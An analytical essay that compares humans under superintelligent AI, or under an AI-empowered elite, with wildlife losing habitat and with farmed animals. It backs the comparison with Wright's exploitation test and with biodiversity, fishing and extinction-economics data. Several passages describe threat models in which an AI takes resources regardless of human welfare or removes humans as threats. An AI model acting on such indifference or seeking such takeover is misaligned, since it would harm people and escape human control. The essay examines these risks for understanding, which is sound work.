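# Habitat destruction or farming: which human treatment of animals foreshadows AI indifference to humans?

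## What is the claim about wildlife, livestock and AI?

People harm animals mainly by using some of them and by taking over the land that others live on. A poultry farmer would have no business without chickens, because he sells their eggs and meat. A palm-oil planter who clears forest in Borneo or Sumatra needs the land, but he would lose nothing if the orangutans living there were gone.

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the position humans may come to occupy with that of animals today. A future AI, or a small group of people in command of powerful AI, might hold as much power over the rest of humanity as humanity holds over other species. What the comparison predicts depends on the animal. Humans in the position of chickens would be kept in large numbers because they were useful, and the conditions they were kept in would harm them. Humans in the position of orangutans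 would be of no use to those in power, who would harm them by taking the land or other resources they depend on. The claim is that the orangutan is the better precedent.

Exploitation is harm done in the course of using the victim, so the stronger party would lose something if the victim vanished. Side-effect harm is harm done in pursuit of something else, such as land, by a party that neither needs the victim nor aims at the harm. Indifference is the attitude of giving another's welfare no weight, for or against, when choosing what to do, and it can accompany either kind of harm. A farmer may depend on his hens for his living and care nothing for how they feel. A planter who is fond of orangutans but clears their forest to grow palm oil is not strictly indifferent, because he gives their welfare some weight, though less than he gives the palm oil.

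### Wright's test

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright had already drawn this distinction for groups of people in *Class Counts* (1997), a study of social class in the Marxist tradition. He wanted to separate exploitation from other ways one group prospers at another's expense. *Foundations of Class Analysis in the Marxist Tradition*, where Wright restates the passage, sets three conditions for exploitation. First, the exploiters' material welfare must depend on the deprivation of the exploited. Second, this must be because the exploited are excluded from some productive resource, such as land. Third, the exclusion must benefit the exploiters by letting them appropriate the labour of the exploited. Wright used the term "nonexploitative economic oppression" for cases where a group gains by shutting others out but takes none of their labour.

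In a chapter of *Class Counts*, republished in Portuguese in *Análise de classes*, Wright (2015) distinguishes exploitation from oppression without exploitation by imagining that the weaker group disappears. Exploiters would lose, because they live on that group's effort, while oppressors who do not exploit would be glad.

Wright's main example compares North America with South Africa. European settlers took the land in both places, but in South Africa they also depended on Africans to work the land and, later, the mines. In the nineteenth century they imposed hut taxes, payable in money, to force self-sufficient peasants into paid labour. Settlers in North America had little need of Native American labour and drove people off the land. Where those people resisted, Wright argued, the settlers could adopt a strategy of genocide. He noted that nobody has ever said of workers what nineteenth-century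 Americans said of Native Americans, that the only good Indian was a dead one.

He did not think it was simple to decide which relation is worse. In a March 2002 lecture, *Class, Exploitation, Oppression*, he pointed out that an oppressor with no use for people can let them leave, and can ignore them as long as they stay out of the way. Native Americans could flee west, and often had to, whereas slaves could not. On balance he still thought exploitation was the lesser evil, and he cited a remark attributed to the economist Joan Robinson that "the one thing worse than being exploited in capitalism is not being exploited". He reasoned that exploited people have some power because they control how hard they work. An exploiter therefore has to supervise them, pay them or win some consent from them, all of which takes effort or money. People whom nobody needs have only the power to resist.

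The test needs two adjustments before it fits animals. Wright was thinking of labour, which workers can withhold, but a chicken raised for meat cannot withhold its body. The farmer's need for chickens therefore ensures that chickens exist without giving any individual hen power over him. The test must also assume that the land remains when the animals disappear, in which case the planter loses nothing if the apes go.

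Wright's test counts only material interests and leaves out kindness and spite. He gave the example of Friedrich Engels, a rich capitalist who supported revolutionary socialism against his own class's interests. By this test, a planter does not need the orangutan even if he would grieve for it.

The North American case also goes further than the planter's, because settlers who killed people to clear the land intended that harm as a means. Their conduct therefore falls outside side-effect harm as defined above. Harm that may begin as a by-product of taking land can become deliberate once the people living there fight back.

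### The analogy in writing about AI

Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. AI companies now openly say they expect to build it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a 13-page policy paper in April 2026 that described superintelligence as transformative enough to call for something like a New Deal. In the same article, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, complained that the labs were all pursuing more intelligence and not asking what kind of beings they were making.

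The writers who shaped the debate about AI risk mostly described AI harming people through indifference, as people harm wildlife when they destroy its habitat. Popular fiction has tended to imagine machines waging war on people or farming them. In the film *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in pods and live off their energy.

The best-known statement comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI with machines that could rebuild matter atom by atom. It would rearrange the solar system to suit its goal, which would kill everyone unless the AI gave some weight to the effects on living things. He wrote that the AI would neither hate people nor love them, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

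That sentence doesn't mention animals, and read literally it describes a kind of use, since the AI consumes the person as a sawmill consumes a tree. Yudkowsky's later wording is closer to the planter's case. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published a challenge from him about a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. For such an AI, leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, meaning the value of whatever else it could have made from the same material. A planter likewise gives up what he could have grown on every hectare he leaves as forest. Caplan accepted that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found much of the surrounding language too full of jargon to say whether he agreed.

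In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas "now depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves", and that the fate of humans would come to depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes him comparing humans, who dominate the planet, with gorillas, which are close to extinction. His comparison is about dependence and doesn't specify what the stronger species wants.

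Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom was more specific: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Removing a threat is deliberate harm, like the settlers' killings, so his scenario covers more than the planter's. He also saw an advantage that humans have over gorillas, which the Oxford Martin School (2014) repeated when it announced the book. Gorillas had no part in making humans, but humans get to make the first move because they build the machine.

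The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a pure example of harm as a side effect. On 8 October 2015, UPI (2015) carried his answers to questions from the public on Reddit. A teacher had asked what to tell students who feared evil machines, and Hawking replied that the danger was competence, not malice. In the full exchange, reproduced in Tegmark (2015), *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, he asks the teacher to imagine running a hydroelectric project with an anthill in the valley that is about to flood: "too bad for the ants". The engineer bears the ants no ill will and is even doing something admirable, since the project supplies green energy. The ants are neither useful nor dangerous to the project. An AI would have reason to take the valley, Hawking said, because more resources help with almost any goal.

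Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, used a road as his example instead of a dam. He did not expect AI to hate people. Humans, he said, love animals and "have a lot of affection for them", but when they want a highway between two cities "we are not asking the animals for permission". He thought humans would "by default" have the same relation with AIs that act on their own behalf. The film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei interviewed him between 2016 and 2019 for the documentary *iHuman*, according to the Guardian's description of the footage, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. The Guardian released a short film from the interviews in November 2023.

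Hawking's engineer has no feelings about ants, while Sutskever's road builders like animals and build the road anyway. If Sutskever's version is right, it is the more worrying one, because it implies that an AI could have some fondness for people and still displace them.

### An elite in place of the machine

The stronger party could also be an AI-empowered elite, a small group whose AI systems supply the labour and force that rulers used to need other people for. A king needed peasants to feed his army and soldiers willing to obey him, and a factory owner needed workers. Being needed gave these people some of the power that Wright described. If machines can do the farming, fighting and factory work, people will lose that power because they are no longer needed.

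In the same set of answers, in the exchange that Tegmark reproduced, Hawking said that if machines produce everything, everyone can live in leisure, provided that the owners share the wealth. If the owners lobby successfully against sharing it, most people could end up "miserably poor". In Wright's terms, this would be oppression without exploitation, because the owners would shut others out of a productive resource without taking their labour. Sutskever's worry in the Guardian film was political. He thought AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

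Wright believed that a version of this relation existed long before modern AI. In *Class, Exploitation, Oppression* he described an American underclass that lacked the skills employers wanted and that the well-off neither exploited nor needed. He said the privileged would be better off if they could make these people disappear with a snap of the fingers. He linked the authorities' repressive treatment of them to the fact that the economy could do without them.

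### The argument in four steps

Put together, these pieces give an argument from the treatment of wild animals to the prospects of humans.

1. Most of the harm that people do to wild animals is a side effect of something else that people are doing.
2. It befalls the animals because they occupy resources that people want, and because people have no use for the animals.
3. A superintelligence, or an AI-empowered elite, would stand in that relation to the rest of humanity.
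4. Humans would then depend on protection as weak as the protection that wildlife has now.

Ecologists rank the causes of wildlife loss, which can test whether most of the harm is a side effect of human activity. Some of the harm is intended, since hunters and fishing fleets kill enormous numbers of wild animals because they want them.

The comparison with wildlife assumes both that an AI would want resources people have and that it would have no use for the people themselves. If it wanted nothing people have, it would presumably leave them alone, much as people leave animals alone in places they have no plans for. An AI that needed people would be in the farmer's position, and farmed animals such as hens would be the precedent.

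The step from animals to humans is a prediction, and it could hold for a superintelligence but fail for a human elite, or the reverse. It holds for a superintelligence only if its goals take so much land, energy or matter that people are crowded out, and if machines can do whatever people could have done for it. The elite case requires AI good enough to replace workers and soldiers and, unlike the superintelligence case, also requires people to come to regard other people roughly as a planter regards apes.

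An orangutan cannot bargain, vote or strike, and it offers nothing of value to a planter who wants to clear its forest. The conclusion about protection is based on this weakness, which leaves the orangutan dependent on other people who would be sorry to see it go. Some of them enjoy seeing or contemplating orangutans, which is aesthetic value. Others value the existence of orangutans whether or not they ever see one, which economists call existence value. David Hume described a similar position in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he held that people would owe gentle treatment, but not justice, to rational creatures far too weak to resist them. According to the argument, humans whom nobody needed would be in the same position, and how well they lived would depend on how much somebody else liked having them around and how much it cost to keep them.

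## Is most human harm to wild animals a side effect?

The argument from wildlife starts from the claim that most of the harm people do to wild animals is a side effect. This is true of the threat to species, but probably not of the number of individual animals killed. Land clearing, river pollution and other side effects of human activity endanger far more species than hunting and fishing do. But fishing fleets deliberately catch more than a trillion wild fish a year, and the available estimates of how many birds, mammals and reptiles die from land clearing are tiny by comparison.

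Ecologists sort harm to wild animals by the activity that causes it, such as farming or fishing, and nobody collected these figures to settle whether most of it is a side effect. Some of their categories include both exploitation and side-effect harm. To tell them apart, we need to know whether the people responsible wanted the animal.

### Ranking the causes of decline

*The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues, 2022) compares five causes of biodiversity loss, or "direct drivers". Land and sea use change is mainly the spread and intensification of farming. Direct exploitation means taking organisms from the wild, mostly by fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade. The other three are pollution, climate change and invasive alien species, which people have carried to places where they did not live before.

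Researchers study some of these drivers, especially climate change, much more than others, so a simple count of papers would reflect their interests as well as the damage. The team therefore used only studies that compared at least two drivers. They read 575 of 45,162 candidates in full and took data from 163. They then split each study's ranking into pairs of drivers. In each pair, the more damaging driver scored 1 and the other 0, and a tie gave each half a point. If a study found that farming had hurt a region's birds more than hunting had, and that hunting had hurt them more than pollution had, farming would score 2, hunting 1 and pollution 0. A global assessment carried fifteen times the weight of a local one.

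The team used these comparisons to give each driver a score from 0 to 4, where 4 would mean that it ranked first in every study. To test whether one driver's lead over another could be due to chance, they redrew the set of studies at random 10,000 times and recalculated the scores each time.

Land and sea use change ranked first overall, direct exploitation second, and pollution third. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (P = 0.92, when the usual threshold is below 0.05), but both ranked significantly ahead of climate change and invasive species.

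Despite the overall tie, the ranking differed between land and sea. On land, land use change ranked significantly above direct exploitation (P = 0.026). In the oceans, direct exploitation ranked first and climate change second, while in rivers and lakes, land use change ranked first and pollution second. Direct exploitation also ranked first in Africa and the Americas, but the differences between regions were not significant.

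Four of the five drivers harm wild animals mostly as a side effect. People don't heat the atmosphere in order to harm polar bears, and a farmer whose fertiliser washes into a river doesn't intend to harm the fish. Most invasions are side effects too. Rats reached many islands as stowaways, and people who deliberately released a foreign species seldom did it to get rid of the native ones. Direct exploitation is therefore level with just one of the four side-effect drivers, the largest.

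The four scores record how often one driver outranked another, not how much damage it did, so adding them together would not show which driver was most harmful. Biodiversity also covers more than harm to animals. It includes plants and changes in the mix of species living in a place, for which climate change ranked first and direct exploitation fourth. The sizes of species' populations are more relevant here. Land use change ranked first on that measure and direct exploitation second, and Jaureguiberry and colleagues suspected that the data might overstate exploitation, because researchers monitor hunted and fished species more closely.

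### Logging and the meaning of "overexploitation"

*The ravages of guns, nets and bulldozers* (Maxwell, Fuller and colleagues, 2016) seems at first to contradict the claim that most human harm to wild animals is a side effect. It analyzed 8,688 species from the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's inventory of species and their extinction risk. Overexploitation threatened 72% of these species and agriculture 62%, with many species facing both threats.

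However, their category of overexploitation includes logging, which accounts for 4,049 of its 6,241 species. For forest animals such as woodpeckers, logging is a form of habitat loss. Loggers have no use for the animals, and by Wright's test, a timber company would lose nothing if the animals vanished and the trees stayed.

Without the 4,049 species threatened by logging, the exploitation category shrinks to 2,192, or about a quarter of the total. Hunting, fishing and gathering threaten at least that many, since people also hunt some of the animals that logging threatens. Some of the 4,049 may be trees that loggers cut for timber, which is exploitation, but not of animals.

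Hogue and Breon, in *The greatest threats to species* (2022), defined overexploitation more narrowly. They counted a species as overexploited only if people were harvesting that species itself, and they moved the unintended effects of logging into habitat destruction. They also used the whole 2019 Red List, which included 20,784 species threatened with extinction. Habitat destruction affected 88.3% of these species and overexploitation 26.6%, close to the quarter left in the earlier figures after logging was removed.

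In a list of every threat to a species, minor threats count as much as the main one. Hogue and Breon therefore drew a random sample of 2,155 species and read the assessors' written reasons for listing each one to find its main threat. When two threats were clearly dominant, they gave each half a point. Habitat destruction was the main threat to 71.3% of species, overexploitation to 7.4%, invasive species and diseases to 6.8%, pollution to 4.7%, and climate change and weather to 1.8%. All of these except overexploitation are largely side effects, and together they were the main threat to about 85% of species. Most of the remaining species had several main threats.

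Even the 7.4% includes some harm that isn't exploitation. *Prevalence of traded bird species in key biodiversity areas* explains that the Red List has separate codes for deliberate hunting and trapping, for their unintended effects, and for persecution or control. A shepherd who poisons wolves means to kill them but doesn't use them, so persecution is neither exploitation nor a side effect. It resembles the settlers' killings in Wright's example. Hogue and Breon reassigned only the logging codes, so persecution and accidental capture remained under overexploitation.

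Accidental capture is a significant threat to animals at sea. *Management and research efforts are failing dolphins, porpoises, and other toothed whales* reports that unintentional catches in small-scale fisheries are a listed threat to 55.8% of small cetacean species, the group that includes dolphins and porpoises, compared with 40.3% for intentional catches in such fisheries. A fisherman who drowns a porpoise in a net set for cod harms it as a side effect, as the planter harms the orangutan, although official statistics count the death under fishing.

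More recent Red List figures are similar. Eyres, Ball and colleagues (2025) report in *LIFE* that agriculture threatens 70% of land vertebrate species and logging 46%, presumably counting only species already at risk. Logging's share was 47% in the 2016 figures.

Small differences between such percentages mean little. According to *A global ecological signal of extinction risk in marine ray-finned fishes*, Red List assessors follow strict numerical criteria when they judge how close a species is to extinction, but have no consistent criteria for deciding which threats apply to it. Some highly threatened species have no threats listed. Uneven record-keeping could easily reverse a lead of 72% to 62%, but it is much less likely to explain a gap between 71% and 7%.

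### The case against ranking threats

Some ecologists think such global rankings do more harm than good. Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022), in *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn’t matter*, argued that the order changes with the place, the kind of animal, the period and the measure used. They wrote that overexploitation is the main threat to birds and mammals, while habitat loss is the greater danger to amphibians. On islands, invasive species often do the most damage. Threats also interact, and about 80% of species face more than one. A logging road, for instance, can let hunters into forest they could not reach before. Bellard and colleagues feared that a single ranking would lead governments to neglect the threats near the bottom, and they wanted scientists to rank the benefits of conservation measures instead.

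Jaureguiberry and colleagues accepted much of the evidence for this. Nearly 30% of their own head-to-head comparisons contradicted the overall ranking, and every driver came first in some studies. But they drew the opposite conclusion, that a ranking has to cover many regions, habitats and kinds of organism because the order varies so much.

Bellard and colleagues have a good case when it comes to government spending, since the people who run a national park in Borneo need to know what threatens Borneo. The argument from wildlife needs only a rough idea of how people usually harm other species, and an average is enough for that. But the variation affects which animals make good examples. According to Bellard and colleagues, large vertebrates are more likely than small ones to suffer from overexploitation, while small ones are more prone to habitat loss or pollution. Writers on AI tend to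 choose gorillas and orangutans, which are large mammals, but a small forest frog would be a clearer example of harm as a side effect.

The order of causes has also changed over time. Bellard and colleagues attribute most extinctions of large animals in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 11,700 years ago, to overexploitation (mostly hunting for food), which a changing climate probably made worse. Habitat loss became a major cause later, as farming intensified.

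### How many species disappear with their habitat

A forest that loses half its area does not lose half its species. Ecologists describe the relation with a formula:

S = cA^z

S is the number of species in a habitat and A is its area. The constant c depends on the region and the kind of organism, and z sets how steeply the number of species rises with area. A common value for z is 0.25. Dividing the formula for the area that remains by the formula for the original area removes c and gives the share of species that survive:

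S(remaining) / S(original) = (A(remaining) / A(original))^0.25

If half the habitat remains, the share of species that survive is 0.5^0.25, or about 0.84, so about 16% disappear. If only a tenth remains, the share is 0.1^0.25, or about 0.56, so about 44% disappear. By this formula, clearing the last tenth wipes out more species than clearing all the rest, because more than half of the original species still live there.

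Clearing habitat reduces the number of animals much faster than the number of species. If a forest's animals are spread evenly and cannot live elsewhere, clearing half the forest kills about half of them, even though 84% of the species survive. Counting only lost species would therefore miss most of the deaths.

The formula is a rule of thumb, and its results depend heavily on z. Halving the habitat eliminates about 10% of species if z is 0.15 and about 22% if z is 0.35. The formula doesn't predict when species will disappear, and a doomed species can linger for decades in a patch too small to sustain it. It also assumes that no forest species can live on cleared land, and it doesn't account for whether the surviving habitat is one block or a hundred fragments. It doesn't identify which species will be lost either, though losing a small valley whose frogs live nowhere else can matter more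 than losing a large tract of ordinary woodland.

Eyres and colleagues applied a similar curve to one species at a time. They estimated how much habitat each of 30,875 land vertebrate species would have without people, then used the ratio of its current habitat to that amount to estimate its chance of surviving the next hundred years. With an exponent of 0.25, a species that still has all its original habitat and loses a tenth of it becomes about 2.6 percentage points less likely to survive. For a species already down to a fifth of its original habitat, losing the same area lowers the chance by about 10.6 points. The team acknowledged that the curve's exact shape is unknown and presumably varies with how a species lives and breeds.

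The harm from a hectare of palm oil can therefore vary widely with how much forest others have already cleared. The orangutan could disappear even if no single planter does anything drastic.

### Counting animals instead of species

Lists of threatened species leave out most of what people do to the animals they use, because people can kill huge numbers of a species without endangering it. In *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023) examined Red List records for 46,755 vertebrate species and found that people take 14,663 of them, or 31%, from the wild for some purpose. People take only 8,037 of these species for food. On land, they take more species for pets than for food.

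The Red List records use as a threat to 5,775 of these species, of which 1,859 are at risk of extinction. It does not list use as a threat to the remaining species that people use, about three-fifths of the total. Among exploited species, use contributes to the risk of extinction for 36% of mammals but only 6% of ray-finned fishes, the group that includes most fish.

Fishing kills more wild vertebrates than any other recorded use of them. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) records the fish catch in tonnes. Mood and Brooke (2024), in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, estimated the number of fish by dividing the tonnage reported for each species by the typical weight of one fish when caught. They took these weights from research articles, seafood sellers' websites and official publications. Where they found no weight for a species,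 they used figures for its relatives or, for catches reported only as "marine fishes", an average across many species.

The Fishcount project estimated that fleets caught an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019. Its estimate for 2019 alone was lower, at 0.98 to 1.9 trillion, because boats landed less anchoveta, a small anchovy that makes up more than a quarter of the total. Fishcount still gives the twenty-year average as its latest figure.

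The range is wide because typical weights are uncertain, and it probably understates how many fish are killed by fishing. It leaves out illegal catches, unwanted fish that crews throw back, and fish that die in lost nets. The fish thrown back are harmed as a side effect, but the trillion or more that reach port were caught because people wanted them. In 2010 more than half of the fish went into fishmeal and oil. Crews seldom stun fish before killing them, and Mood and Brooke describe their welfare during and after capture as generally very poor.

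No comparable worldwide figure exists for animals that die when people clear land. The best-documented estimate comes from Australia. Finn and Stephens (2017), in *The invisible harm*, calculated that clearing in Queensland and New South Wales kills more than 50 million mammals, birds and reptiles a year. They multiplied the number of animals that typically live on a hectare by the number of hectares cleared, using animal densities from two earlier reports and newer clearing rates of 296,000 hectares a year in Queensland and 13,000 in New South Wales.

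The calculation assumes that nearly all the animals on cleared land die, and Finn and Stephens describe how. To clear large areas, operators drag a chain between two tractors, pulling down whatever stands in its path. Falling trees crush some animals, and others suffer internal injuries when the hollow they are sheltering in hits the ground. Machines bury lizards and small mammals in their burrows. Survivors often hide in the heaps of fallen timber, which the operators later burn or chip.

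Many animals survive the felling itself. In one Western Australian forest, 65 possums were in the hollows of trees that loggers felled, and 17% of them died in the fall. Most greater gliders, marsupials that glide between trees, escaped as the trees fell. But Tyndale-Biscoe and Smith (1969), cited by Finn and Stephens, found that clear-felling killed over 90% of the gliders in the area, most of them probably within a week. The gliders had lost their food and shelter, and few moved into the neighbouring forest, even though it had room for them. Where neighbouring habitat is already occupied, newcomers may have to fight for food and territory. Other survivors of clearing starve, die of heat or disease, or are killed by predators over the following months.

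People who order land clearing need not want to harm animals, so the harm is a side effect, but it is not an accident. Finn and Stephens argued that because the deaths are so predictable, a decision to clear native vegetation is also a decision to kill most or all of the animals living in it.

Fifty million deaths in two Australian states are not directly comparable with a worldwide catch of fish, but the difference in area doesn't explain a gap this wide. According to an earlier report, land clearing in Queensland killed about 100 million animals a year when farmers and developers cleared 445,900 hectares annually, or roughly 224 animals per hectare. At that density, people would have to clear about 4.9 billion hectares a year, around a third of the Earth's land surface, to kill as many vertebrates as the lower estimate of the fish catch. Tropical forest may hold more animals per hectare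 than Queensland does, and roads, pollution and introduced predators also kill animals, but these would have to add an enormous number of deaths to change the result.

The claim that most individual victims die because people want them is safe only for vertebrates, since including insects could change the result. A hectare of woodland can hold millions of insects. If the figure were four million and all of them died, clearing in the two Australian states alone would kill more than a trillion insects a year, about as many as the lower estimate of fish caught worldwide. It is much harder to judge whether an insect can suffer, and how much its death matters if it can, than to judge whether a possum's death matters.

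### Might fewer wild animals mean less suffering?

Some writers on wild-animal suffering, including the essayist Brian Tomasik, doubt that destroying habitat is bad for animals overall. Many species produce hundreds or thousands of young, nearly all of which starve, freeze or get eaten soon after birth. If such lives contain more suffering than pleasure, people who replace a forest with a pasture that supports fewer wild animals may unintentionally do some good by reducing suffering.

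Even Finn and Stephens, who want governments to take the harm from clearing more seriously, grant that wild animals suffer severely and in large numbers without human involvement. The implications for habitat loss are much less certain. They depend on whether short lives are bad on balance, which nobody knows how to measure, and on what replaces the forest. Farmland also has mice and insects, which may breed faster than the animals they displaced.

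Even if Tomasik is right, the glider that starves after its tree comes down is worse off because of the clearing. Any benefit would come from future gliders never being born, which doesn't help the one that starves. The objection also applies to fishing, since most young fish die early too, so it gives no reason to think side effects are the smaller part of the harm.

This argument has even less force when applied to humans. Most people think their lives are worth living and can say so. If a more powerful party drove people off their land, they would hardly be consoled to learn that fewer people would be born there to suffer.

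### Which count the argument needs

Most vertebrates that people kill in the wild are probably fish that somebody wanted. But the main danger to most threatened species is probably the loss of their habitat to people who have no use for the species themselves. Counting by species fits the comparison with AI better, because humans are a single species and the question is what tends to happen to a species when a more powerful one wants its resources. A few species of small, very numerous fish dominate the count of individuals. Anchoveta alone make up more of it than all land mammals combined, and the number killed is little evidence of how people treat the other species in their power.

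The first step of the argument therefore needs to be narrowed to the claim that when people endanger another species, they usually do so as a side effect. That claim holds well on land and less well at sea. It also leaves out the suffering of individual animals in species not at risk of extinction, so anyone who worries more about how humans would live under a more powerful party than about whether they would survive has reason to give fishing more weight.

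| Measure | Result | Larger source of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of five drivers, all habitats (Jaureguiberry and colleagues) | Land and sea use change first, direct exploitation second; P = 0.92 | No clear leader between the top two |
| Same ranking, land only | Land use change first; P = 0.026 | Side effects |
| Same ranking, oceans only | Direct exploitation first, climate change second | Mainly use, with some accidental catch |
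| All threats to 8,688 species (Maxwell and colleagues) | Overexploitation 72%, agriculture 62% | Side effects, once logging counts as habitat loss |
| Main threat to each species (Hogue and Breon) | Habitat destruction 71.3%, overexploitation 7.4% | Side effects |
| Vertebrates killed per year (Mood and Brooke; Finn and Stephens) | 1.1–2.2 trillion fish caught worldwide; over 50 million animals killed by clearing in two Australian states | Use |

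## Does being useful to people protect an animal?

Usefulness protects animals only if somebody controls access to them and keeping them earns more than selling them all or using the land for something else. Cattle meet these conditions, whales never did, and workhorses stopped meeting them when tractors became cheaper. An animal that nobody has a use for is in less danger from hunters, but it earns nothing for the owner of the land it lives on.

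### Hunting a species to extinction for profit

A whaling company might not look after whales, even though it would go out of business without them. The mathematician Colin Clark explained why in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), where he treated living animals as an investment. Their owner can let them breed and sell the young later, or kill them now and invest the money elsewhere. Suppose a population worth $1 million grows by at most 3% a year, while other investments pay 5%. The owner gains at most $30,000 a year by leaving the animals alive, and $50,000 a year by selling them all and investing the proceeds.

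Ecologists often describe the yearly growth of a population with this formula:

H(x) = gx(1 − x/K)

Here x is the number of animals, K is the largest number the habitat can support, and g is the growth rate when animals are few and food is plentiful. If catching an animal always costs the same, the most profitable population is the one at which an extra animal adds to growth at the rate of interest, r:

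g(1 − 2x/K) = r

If g is 10% and r is 5%, the owner profits most by keeping a quarter of the animals the habitat could support. The left side of the equation can never exceed g, so if g is below r, no population size satisfies it and the most profitable number to keep is zero.

In practice, the last few animals are hard to find, and the search may cost more than they are worth. Clark therefore set two conditions for profitable extinction. Other investments must pay well above the species' fastest rate of growth, and hunters must be able to profit from even the last animals. Economists have disagreed about how often the second condition holds. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, argued that a similar model predicted extinction only because of its special assumptions about harvesting, and that under a more established assumption even a species that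 breeds very slowly should survive.

The science writer Jeremy Cherfas, in *The price of whales*, summed up Clark's point as "money multiplies faster than whales". It made matters worse that nobody owned the whales in the open ocean, so a crew had no reason to spare a whale that the next crew could kill. Economists call this open access, and it leads hunters to keep going until the price of an animal only just covers the cost of catching it. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), the total weight of the world's marine mammals has fallen from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to about 40 million today, mainly because of industrial whaling in the mid-twentieth century. Their numbers have recovered only partly since a ban on commercial hunting of great whales took effect in 1986.

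### Paying for land

Clark's model came from the economics of fishing, in which the habitat is a given because few people want the sea for anything else. On land, people decide how much habitat a species gets. The economist Timothy Swanson added this decision to the model in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised* (1994). He argued that a country chooses which species to keep much as an investor chooses assets. It keeps those that are both valuable and fast-growing, and a species that is low in value or slow-growing is at risk of extinction.

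In his doctoral thesis, *The International Regulation of Extinction*, Swanson sets out three ways people can drive a species extinct. They may sell off a valuable species that breeds slowly, as loggers do with tropical hardwoods. They may leave a moderately valuable one unguarded, so that anyone can hunt it. Or they may convert a species' habitat to another use, which can wipe out plants and insects that nobody has named. Swanson thought land conversion explained most extinctions.

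In simplified form, his condition for leaving another hectare to a species is:

(profit per animal × extra animals per year) / price of the hectare ≥ r

If each animal brings a profit of $40 and another hectare adds two animals a year, that hectare earns $80 a year. With interest at 5%, the hectare is worth keeping for wildlife only if it would sell for $1,600 or less. If the animals bring no profit, the hectare earns nothing from wildlife and goes to another use as soon as one is profitable.

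### A hectare of maize or antelope

In this invented example, a landowner has a hectare of savanna with antelope on it. Growing maize there would yield two tonnes a year and cost $300 a year, including the cost of clearing the land, spread over many years. At $200 a tonne, the maize would make a profit of $100 a year. Keeping the antelope and selling only as many as the herd can replace would make $80 a year.

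Now suppose that nobody wants to eat or hunt antelope, but many people are glad they exist. Keeping this hectare's antelope is worth $140 a year to them in total. Most of them pay nothing, because they can be glad about the antelope without paying, and the owner receives only $20 from a charity. The owner clears the land whenever maize would earn more than that.

| Maize price per tonne | Yearly return from maize | Harvested herd, earning $80 | Herd valued only for existing, earning $20 | The same herd if everyone paid, earning $140 |
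|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $0 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| $180 | $60 | Kept | Cleared | Kept |
| $200 | $100 | Cleared | Cleared | Kept |
| $230 | $160 | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |

The harvested herd survives until maize reaches $190 a tonne, while the herd that depends on charity is gone once maize passes $160. If everyone who valued the antelope paid for them, they would be safe up to $220. Swanson saw the same problem worldwide. Wild species give humanity insurance against crop failure and information useful for medicine, but the countries that keep them cannot charge for most of these benefits. He proposed that other countries pay them to leave the land alone.

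A temporary rise in the maize price can do permanent damage. If the price climbs from $180 to $200 for a few years and then falls back, an owner who has cleared the land probably won't restore it, because the antelope are gone and the money spent on clearing can't be recovered.

Clark's problem also remains. If the owner could sell all the antelope at once for $2,000, investing the money at 5% would earn $100 a year instead of $80, and the land would still be free for maize.

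### The weight of the world's mammals

If usefulness protects animals, useful ones should be plentiful, and among mammals they are. In *The global biomass of wild mammals*, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) estimated that livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, including about 420 million tonnes of cattle, and that humans weigh about 390 million. Wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes (plausible range 13 to 38 million), roughly the same as domestic dogs.

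The team found population counts for only 392 species of wild land mammal and used a machine-learning model to estimate the other 4,413. Critics instead used local population densities, which gave 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that this method implied unreasonably large populations, with about 85% of the weight in ten species. The dispute matters for conservation, but it has little effect on the comparison with livestock. Even if wild land mammals weighed 100 million tonnes, livestock would still weigh six times as much.

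The same group has since extended its estimates back to 1850. The Weizmann Institute reports that the combined mass of humans and domesticated mammals has grown from about 200 million tonnes to 1,100 million since then, while that of wild mammals has fallen from about 200 million to 60 million. Wild land mammals alone fell from roughly 70 million tonnes to 20 million.

Wild land mammals did not necessarily decline because they were useless to people. African elephants in 1850 together weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do now, so their decline accounts for perhaps a third of the total loss. People killed many of them for ivory, which made elephants valuable and, where nobody guarded them, easy to profit from.

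Usefulness did not always protect a domesticated animal's wild ancestor. Farmers bred cattle from the aurochs, and the cattle were easier to handle. The aurochs came to compete with them for grazing, and it died out in Poland in 1627.

### What happened to working horses

American farm horses show what can happen to a useful animal when people no longer need its work. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958. Horses could pull ploughs as well as before, but tractors had become better and cheaper. In one study of Southern farms, tractors cut the operating cost of some tasks by up to half.

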